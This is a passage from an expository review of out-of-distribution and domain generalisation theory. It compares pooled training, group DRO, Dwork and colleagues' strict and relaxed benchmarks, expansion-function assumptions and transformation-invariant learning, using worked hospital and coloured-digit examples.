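Adding domains clearly helped, but it helped pooled training about as much as group DRO. With many random agreement rates, colour becomes uninformative on average, so pooling the data is enough to remove the shortcut. Each domain also supplied the same number of images, so the total data grew with the number of domains. The results suggest that a shortage of domains limits all methods, but not that specialised methods would outperform pooled training on larger benchmarks.

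The original version of the coloured digits has another problem, which is that the new domain, with its reversed colours, is not drawn from the same distribution as the training domains. Adding a hundred more training domains like the existing two, with agreement rates between 80 and 90 per cent, would still make colour look more reliable than shape.

### How much room is there above pooled training?

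Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, ask how far any method could improve on pooled training. They assume covariate shift, so the posterior is the same in every domain, and they measure average risk over random domains. For typical classes, the excess risk of pooled training over the best predictor in the class is at most of order

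$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N},$$

with n examples in each of N domains. They prove that no method can have a better rate on every problem of this kind. The hard cases behind the two terms are a family in which all domains are identical, where the total number of examples is what counts, and a family in which each domain contains only one input, where extra examples are worthless.

They conclude that no method can substantially outperform pooled training in this setting. This is right about the rate, but the constants allow a larger improvement than it suggests. If the relevant complexity measure falls as one over the square root of the sample size, their upper bound is nearly ten times their lower bound. Another method might therefore reach the same excess risk with about a ninetieth of the domains, such as one training hospital instead of 90, without contradicting either bound.

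Gouk and colleagues also study two kinds of similarity between domains. If no predictor's risk differs by more than σ between any two domains, having few training domains adds at most σ to the bound on excess risk. With σ = 0.02, that is two percentage points. If no input is more than ρ times as likely in one domain as in another, the excess risk is at most

$$2\rho\times(\text{complexity term})+(\rho-1)\times(\text{training error}),$$

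where the complexity term shrinks with the total number of examples. A single domain can then be enough if the class contains the true labelling rule, because the training data eventually covers every input that matters. The hospital whose scanner leaves no mark on its images violates this condition, since its images never occur in the training data.

### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

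The bounds of Dwork and colleagues require a number of domains proportional to one over the permitted share of failures, while those of Wang and Gouk require a number proportional to one over the square of the excess error. The same difference appears in ordinary statistics. If a predictor passes at all of 299 randomly chosen hospitals, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at no more than 1 per cent of hospitals. But if it fails at about 10 per cent, estimating that share to within one percentage point with the same confidence takes about 3,500 hospitals. The learner is in the first situation when a universal predictor exists, because at least one candidate then passes in every domain.

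The hard cases of Gouk and colleagues contain no such candidate. When a domain has only one input with a fixed label, a predictor's error rate is either 0 or 1, so a universal predictor with u below 1 would have to be right in almost all domains. The proof assigns the labels by coin toss, and once the inputs far outnumber the VC dimension, the class is unlikely to contain a predictor that fits them all. The feature-selection theorem of Garg and colleagues also excludes these cases, and so avoids the 1/√N term, by assuming that robust features determine the label without noise.

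The results also use different measures of success. In the example where pooling picks the predictor with an average error of 25 per cent over the one with a constant 30 per cent, that choice is the best by the standard of Gouk and colleagues but wrong by the standard of Dwork and colleagues. So a theorem that favours pooled training on average risk does not count against group DRO or EQRM when the aim is low risk in nearly every domain.

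The lower bounds also do not apply to marginal transfer learning where it is most useful. Gouk and colleagues consider learners that return a fixed function of x, and covariate shift rules out problems such as the moving threshold, in which the right label for x depends on the domain. Dwork and colleagues likewise give their learner no information about the new domain. They leave open whether unlabelled inputs from that domain would let a learner succeed with fewer than G training domains.

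## What can be guaranteed if the new domain is not a random draw?

The bounds on the number of training domains assume independent draws, and 300 real hospitals may amount to far fewer than 300 of these. Eastwood and colleagues concede that independence rarely holds in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers. Suppose 300 training hospitals belong to 30 networks of ten, and the hospitals in each network use the same scanners and software, so a model succeeds at all ten or fails at all ten. Even if the networks are random draws, the chance that none of them is in the worst 1 per cent is 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). For 300 independent hospitals, it would be 5 per cent.

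Hospitals also change, so a random sample describes them only as they were when it was taken. If one supplier later updates the software at a third of all hospitals and the update makes the predictor fail there, the predictor will then fail at at least a third of hospitals, however low its failure rate was in the sample.

The most common problem is probably that researchers train on the sites whose data they can get, as in the pneumonia study. If a fifth of all clinics are rural and none of them ever shares data, a predictor can pass at every training site, however many there are, and still fail at a fifth of all clinics. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the test domains in the WILDS benchmark tend to be harder than the training domains, so the two may not be draws from the same meta-distribution either.

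### Drawing the hospitals at random

Eastwood and colleagues propose picking 100 American hospitals at random before collecting any data, which would make the assumption true by design. Because the randomness comes from the selection, the sample represents the national list of hospitals even if half of them buy from the same supplier. If a predictor fixed in advance passes at all 100, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails at no more than 3 per cent of the hospitals on the list.

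They admit that the process may seem expensive, slow and vulnerable, for example to new hospitals that were not on the list. Also, if 30 of the 100 hospitals decline because they have nobody to label images, the guarantee covers only the kind of hospital that accepts. The remote clinics that most need the predictor are likely to be among those that decline. Random selection also doesn't protect against later changes, and Eastwood and colleagues leave dependence over time to future work. The repeated game allows domains to change over time, but only for a learner that gets feedback after every round.

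### Competing with the worst surviving predictor

In 2020, Deng and colleagues asked whether data from well-funded research hospitals could produce a predictor that works for every population of interest. Dwork and colleagues study this question in *Rural Readiness* without assuming any link between the hospitals and the target clinic. An adversary may choose all k source domains and the target domain. The only assumption is that the class contains a universal predictor, whose error rate is at most u on every source but may be high on the target.

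No learner can promise a low error rate on such a target, so they define a competitive goal. Fix a threshold v above u. Each source eliminates the predictors whose error rate there exceeds v, and the survivors form the strict benchmark S(v). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned predictor f̂ must satisfy

$$R_{D'}(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in S(v)}R_{D'}(f)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every domain } D',$$

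where ε is a small slack. In words, it must do nearly as well on any target as the worst survivor does there. A learner that returns any survivor meets this goal automatically, since no survivor does worse than the worst one.

The promise can be empty, as the earlier example of the scanner marks shows. The labelling rules of worlds 1 and 2 both make no errors at hospital A, so both remain possible. At hospital B one of them is wrong about every patient, so the promise allows an error rate of 100 per cent. Adding a source hospital with unmarked images would eliminate one of the rules, and the promise would then limit the error rate at B, provided that B's labels follow the remaining rule.

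Dwork and colleagues consider this behaviour appropriate, because source data alone give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. But a clinic would want to know whether its own guarantee is empty, and it cannot tell from the bound. Unlabelled images from the clinic could help. If two survivors disagree on 40 per cent of them, exactly one is wrong on each of those images, so at least one survivor has an error rate of 20 per cent or more. Agreement is less informative, because the survivors may all be wrong on the same images.

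### The cost of testing every hospital

Dwork and colleagues also define a relaxed benchmark, which keeps every predictor whose error rate exceeds v on at most a fraction γ of the sources. This suits someone who suspects that a few of the source hospitals are anomalous. For the hardest classes of VC dimension d, the total number of labelled source examples needed is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

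$$\underbrace{\frac{v}{(v-u)^2}\;k\left(d+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}_{\text{strict benchmark}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{v}{(v-u)^2}\;\frac1\gamma\left(d+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}_{\text{relaxed benchmark}}.$$

Suppose the universal predictor errs on at most 5 per cent of patients (u = 0.05), the threshold is 10 per cent (v = 0.10), d = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The leading factor is then 0.10/0.05² = 40, and the bracket is about 103.

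| Benchmark | Hospitals | Labelled patients in total | Average per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 412,000 | 4,120 |
| Relaxed | 100 | 41,200 | 412 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 4,120,000 | 4,120 |
| Relaxed | 1,000 | 41,200 | 41 |

Because the formulas leave out constants, only the ratios between these figures mean much. Lowering v from 0.10 to 0.06 strengthens the guarantee by shrinking the benchmark, but it multiplies the resources required by 15.

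The relaxed benchmark requires smaller samples but allows predictors to fail on some sources. With γ = 0.1 and 100 source hospitals, a predictor can fail at ten of them and still qualify. If exactly ten of the sources are rural, the benchmark includes predictors that fail at every rural hospital, and those are the sources most like the clinic the method is meant to serve. For such a target, allowing failure at a tenth of the sources may be too permissive.

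### Why every hospital needs its own examples

The proof of the strict lower bound uses a class of kM + 1 predictors, each of which returns a different yes-or-no item in a patient's record as the diagnosis. One predictor is universal, with error rate u at every hospital. The others are divided into k groups of M, one group for each hospital. Each of these has an error rate slightly above v at its own group's hospital and u at all the others, so only data from that hospital can eliminate it.

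Distinguishing an error rate of u from one of v takes about v/(v − u)² patients, and picking out one predictor among M takes about ln M times as many. The learner must do this at each of the k hospitals, which produces the factor k. A class of VC dimension at most d can contain up to 2^d such predictors, so ln M is roughly proportional to d.

On the target domain, the items are independent coin tosses and the label is the item that the universal predictor reads. Every rival predictor is therefore wrong half the time, so a learner that meets the goal has in effect identified the universal predictor exactly. The problem is hard although the universal predictor makes no errors on this target, and the bound holds even if the learner only has to do well on this one target.

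Dwork and colleagues prove the relaxed lower bound by repeating hospitals. With k = 100 and γ = 0.1, they start from nine distinct hospitals and list each at least eleven times. A rival that fails at one of the nine therefore fails at eleven or more of the hundred, which is more than the relaxed benchmark allows. This makes the problem as hard as a strict one with nine hospitals, and nine is about 1/γ.

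A learner can come close to these lower bounds by sampling hospitals. It repeatedly picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of patients there, and records which predictors err on more than 7.5 per cent of the batch, a threshold halfway between u and v. In the running example, the batches are large enough that the universal predictor exceeds the threshold in less than 0.4 per cent of them, while any predictor outside the relaxed benchmark exceeds it in more than 8 per cent. The learner returns the predictor that exceeds the threshold in the fewest batches. The number of batches needed depends on the gap between these two percentages and on d, but not on k.

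Another learner in the paper checks every set of eleven hospitals and rejects a predictor if its average error on any set is too high. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ such sets, but each patient counts towards every set that contains their hospital, and the required sample size grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of sets, and this logarithm is about 33. The proofs for both learners show how much data is needed, but neither learner is a practical algorithm, because Dwork and colleagues set aside the computation needed to search the class of predictors.

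Multi-distribution learning needs a factor of only about k + d, rather than kd, because it allows any combination of predictors that does well on the sources. A majority vote of several predictors may pass at every hospital without belonging to the class, and then no surviving predictor's error on the target bounds the vote's error there.

If the class contains every majority vote of its members, the methods that need fewer examples do apply. A vote is wrong only when at least half its members are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average. The number of examples needed is then about (k + d + ln(1/δ))/(v − 2u)², as long as v exceeds 2u. The running example narrowly fails this condition. With v = 0.20, the formula gives about 20,300 examples, compared with 91,600 for the strict benchmark in general. Dwork and colleagues call closure under majority vote a strong condition, and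 few familiar classes satisfy it. Cut-off rules on one measurement do, but linear rules on several measurements generally don't.

### If the domains are random after all

The relaxed benchmark also pays off under the older assumption. Suppose the k hospitals are independent draws from a meta-distribution. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every predictor in the relaxed benchmark has an error rate above a level slightly higher than v in at most a share

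$$\gamma+C\left(\sqrt{\gamma a}+a\right)$$

of new domains. Here C is a constant and a is roughly the domain shattering dimension divided by k.

The learner that Dwork and colleagues analysed in 2025 estimates every predictor's error accurately at every hospital, so the total number of labelled patients it needs grows in proportion to k. The relaxed learner avoids this growth. Setting γ to 0.01 means accepting failure in about 1 per cent of new domains. In the running example, the relaxed learner then needs on the order of 412,000 labelled patients, whether there are 1,000 hospitals or 100,000. It still needs enough hospitals to make *a* small, so it reduces the number of labels required but not the number of hospitals.

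The theorem concerns the predictor the learner returns. It does not imply that, at most new hospitals, all the surviving predictors do well, since each may fail at a different 1 per cent of hospitals.

### A few labelled patients from the new clinic

One might hope that a remote clinic could shorten the whole process by labelling a few dozen of its own patients. In the worst case it cannot. The number of source examples required stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of labelled target patients reaches the order of

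$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With that many patients, ordinary learning from the clinic's own data would succeed without any sources. For d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the number is about 10,300 if ε is 0.1 and about a million if ε is 0.01.

In the hard case, the target labels are noisy. For ε = 0.01, the universal predictor is correct for about 54 per cent of the target's patients and every rival for about 50 per cent, so each labelled patient gives very little information about which predictor is universal. If the clinic's sample supplies half of the information needed, the learner must get the other half from the sources. Each hospital has its own group of rivals to eliminate, so the learner needs about half the original number of patients at every hospital. If the universal predictor makes no errors on the target, ε replaces ε² in the formula, and about 1,000 patients would be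 enough for ε = 0.1.

The theorem concerns classes built to be difficult. For the two kinds of clinic with opposite labels, one labelled image is enough. Real problems presumably lie between these cases, so the theorem does not justify discarding labels a clinic already has.

### Assuming that stable features stay fairly stable

Getting a stronger promise requires some link between the sources and the target. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that features which barely vary among the training domains do not vary wildly elsewhere. A feature here is any number φ computed from the input. Its variation over a set of domains is

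$$V(\varphi)=\max_{y}\;\max_{D,D'}\;\mathrm{TV}\big(P_D(\varphi\mid y),\,P_{D'}(\varphi\mid y)\big),$$

where TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It compares patients with the same diagnosis at different hospitals. A feature is informative if its distribution differs between diagnoses in every training domain.

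The assumption is that some expansion function s satisfies

$$V_{\text{all}}(\varphi)\le s\big(V_{\text{train}}(\varphi)\big)$$

for every sufficiently informative feature. The function must be increasing, and s(x) must go to zero as x does. A feature that is perfectly stable in training must therefore be perfectly stable everywhere.

In the coloured digits example, colour agrees with the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time in the training domains and 10 per cent of the time in the new one, so its variation is 0.1 in training and 0.8 overall. The domains differ only in that rate, so the variation of every other feature of the images either grows by the same factor of eight or is zero. The assumption therefore holds with s(x) = 8x. If colour always agreed with the label in training and never in the new domain, its variation would go from 0 to 1, which no expansion function allows. Ye and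 colleagues call such a problem unlearnable. The scanner that marks every image is another example.

For a network whose last layer is linear, Ye and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\text{all domains}}R_D(f)-\max_{\text{training domains}}R_D(f)\;\le\;C\,s(V_{\text{train}}),$$

where V_train is now the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features that enter the last layer, with the weights scaled to length 1. The constant C depends on the number of features and the maximum loss. On the coloured digits, the colour rule's worst error rate rises from 20 to 90 per cent, a gap of 0.7, while s(0.1) is 0.8. The shape rule has no variation and no gap. They also construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant times s(V_train), so the dependence on s can't be improved in general.

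The theorem assumes that every label is equally common in every domain, and otherwise needs an extra term. It also assumes that the training distributions are known exactly, so it does not give the number of patients needed to measure V_train.

To check the assumption, Ye and colleagues trained thousands of networks on OfficeHome and plotted the variation of about 2 million features in the training domains against their variation in all domains. Among features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, those that were stable in training stayed fairly stable elsewhere. Without that restriction, some features with almost no variation in training varied a great deal elsewhere, and no expansion function fitted.

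Drawing this plot required data from the unseen domains, which a practitioner does not have. A hospital network could instead hold out each of its training hospitals in turn and measure how much the variation grows when it adds that hospital back. This would show how steep s must be for hospitals like its own. It would not prove that s exists, because for any finite set of points with nonzero training variation, some expansion function is steep enough to pass above them all.

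The theorem needs the assumption to hold for features as uninformative as the least informative combination that enters the last layer. A network with 2,000 features probably has some combination that carries almost no information about the label, and the plot shows the assumption failing for features like that.

The idea is more useful as a guide to choosing models. Ye and colleagues score each trained network by its validation accuracy minus a multiple of the average variation of its features, both of which can be computed from the training domains. They set the multiple by comparing the spread of accuracy with the spread of variation among the better networks. Using this score to select from 200 networks in each case raised the average accuracy in unseen domains from 84.9 to 86.6 per cent on PACS, from 67.1 to 68.1 on OfficeHome and from 75.7 to 76.3 on VLCS. Accuracy rose for nine of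 the twelve choices of unseen domain and fell for one. The paper gives no error bars for these results, and two large gains on artistic images account for more than half of the total gain.

### Assuming a known list of transformations

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, use one source domain D and a set 𝒯 of transformations. Each transformation T changes the input and leaves its label alone, as when a scanner rotates an image or covers part of it. The possible targets are the domains T(D) that result. The learner applies every transformation to its training data and picks the predictor with the lowest error under the worst of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its predictor satisfies

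$$\max_{T\in\mathcal T}R_{T(D)}(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f}\max_{T\in\mathcal T}R_{T(D)}(f)+\varepsilon$$

if the number of labelled examples is of order (d′ + ln(1/δ))/ε². Here d′ is the VC dimension of the class of all rules that first transform the input and then classify it.

For a finite list, d′ is at most of order d plus the logarithm of the number of transformations, so allowing for a hundred possible scanners takes hardly more training data than allowing for one. The learner can produce all hundred versions of each image itself, whereas in multi-distribution learning it has to collect data on patients from every source. For linear transformations, such as rotating or masking an image, d′ can be no larger than d even if the list is infinite. This holds if the classifier begins by multiplying the input by a matrix, because transforming the input first only gives a different matrix. Montasser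 and colleagues include convolutional networks here, but the argument doesn't seem to cover them, because it needs the first matrix to be unrestricted, and combining a convolution with a rotation generally doesn't give another convolution of the same form.

The assumption solves the two-hospital problem if the learner knows what B's scanner does. If the scanner only omits the mark, the learner can erase the marks from A's images, train on the result and be right at B in world 1. If the scanner also stores pictures as negatives, the learner can invert the images as well and be right in world 2. But if the list contains both possibilities, every predictor's error rates under the two add up to 1, so no predictor can guarantee an error rate below one half. Listing more transformations than necessary can therefore weaken the guarantee.

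When it is unclear which transformations matter, Montasser and colleagues propose choosing the predictor that has a training error of at most ε under as many of them as possible. If some predictor in the class has a true error below ε/3 under k transformations, then with enough data the chosen predictor has a true error of at most 3ε under at least k. In their example, one predictor errs on 1 per cent of cases under two transformations and 49 per cent under a third, while another errs on 49 per cent under all three. The worst-case rule may choose either, but this counting rule chooses the first. Like the relaxed benchmark, it allows high error in some domains, which may include the new clinic.

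This assumption is the easiest to examine directly of those that replace the random draw. A radiologist can look at transformed images and judge whether the diagnosis still holds, and an engineer can find out how a clinic's scanner alters images. If no transformation on the list makes the source images look like unlabelled images from the clinic, the list is incomplete, but unlabelled images cannot confirm that the source labels still apply.

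Someone still has to list the transformations, and differences in diet or genetics are much harder to express as operations on an image than a missing mark. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* partly addresses this. It considers transformations that alter only the non-causal part of the input, and allows a learner to infer them from several training domains when prior knowledge is not enough to specify them. If the causal mechanism is the same in every domain, a learner that has all these transformations needs data from only one domain to find the predictor with the best worst-case performance. The paper shows that a suitable subset of the transformations is enough. However, inferring them from data brings back the original difficulty, because the learner cannot infer a difference that never occurs among the training hospitals.
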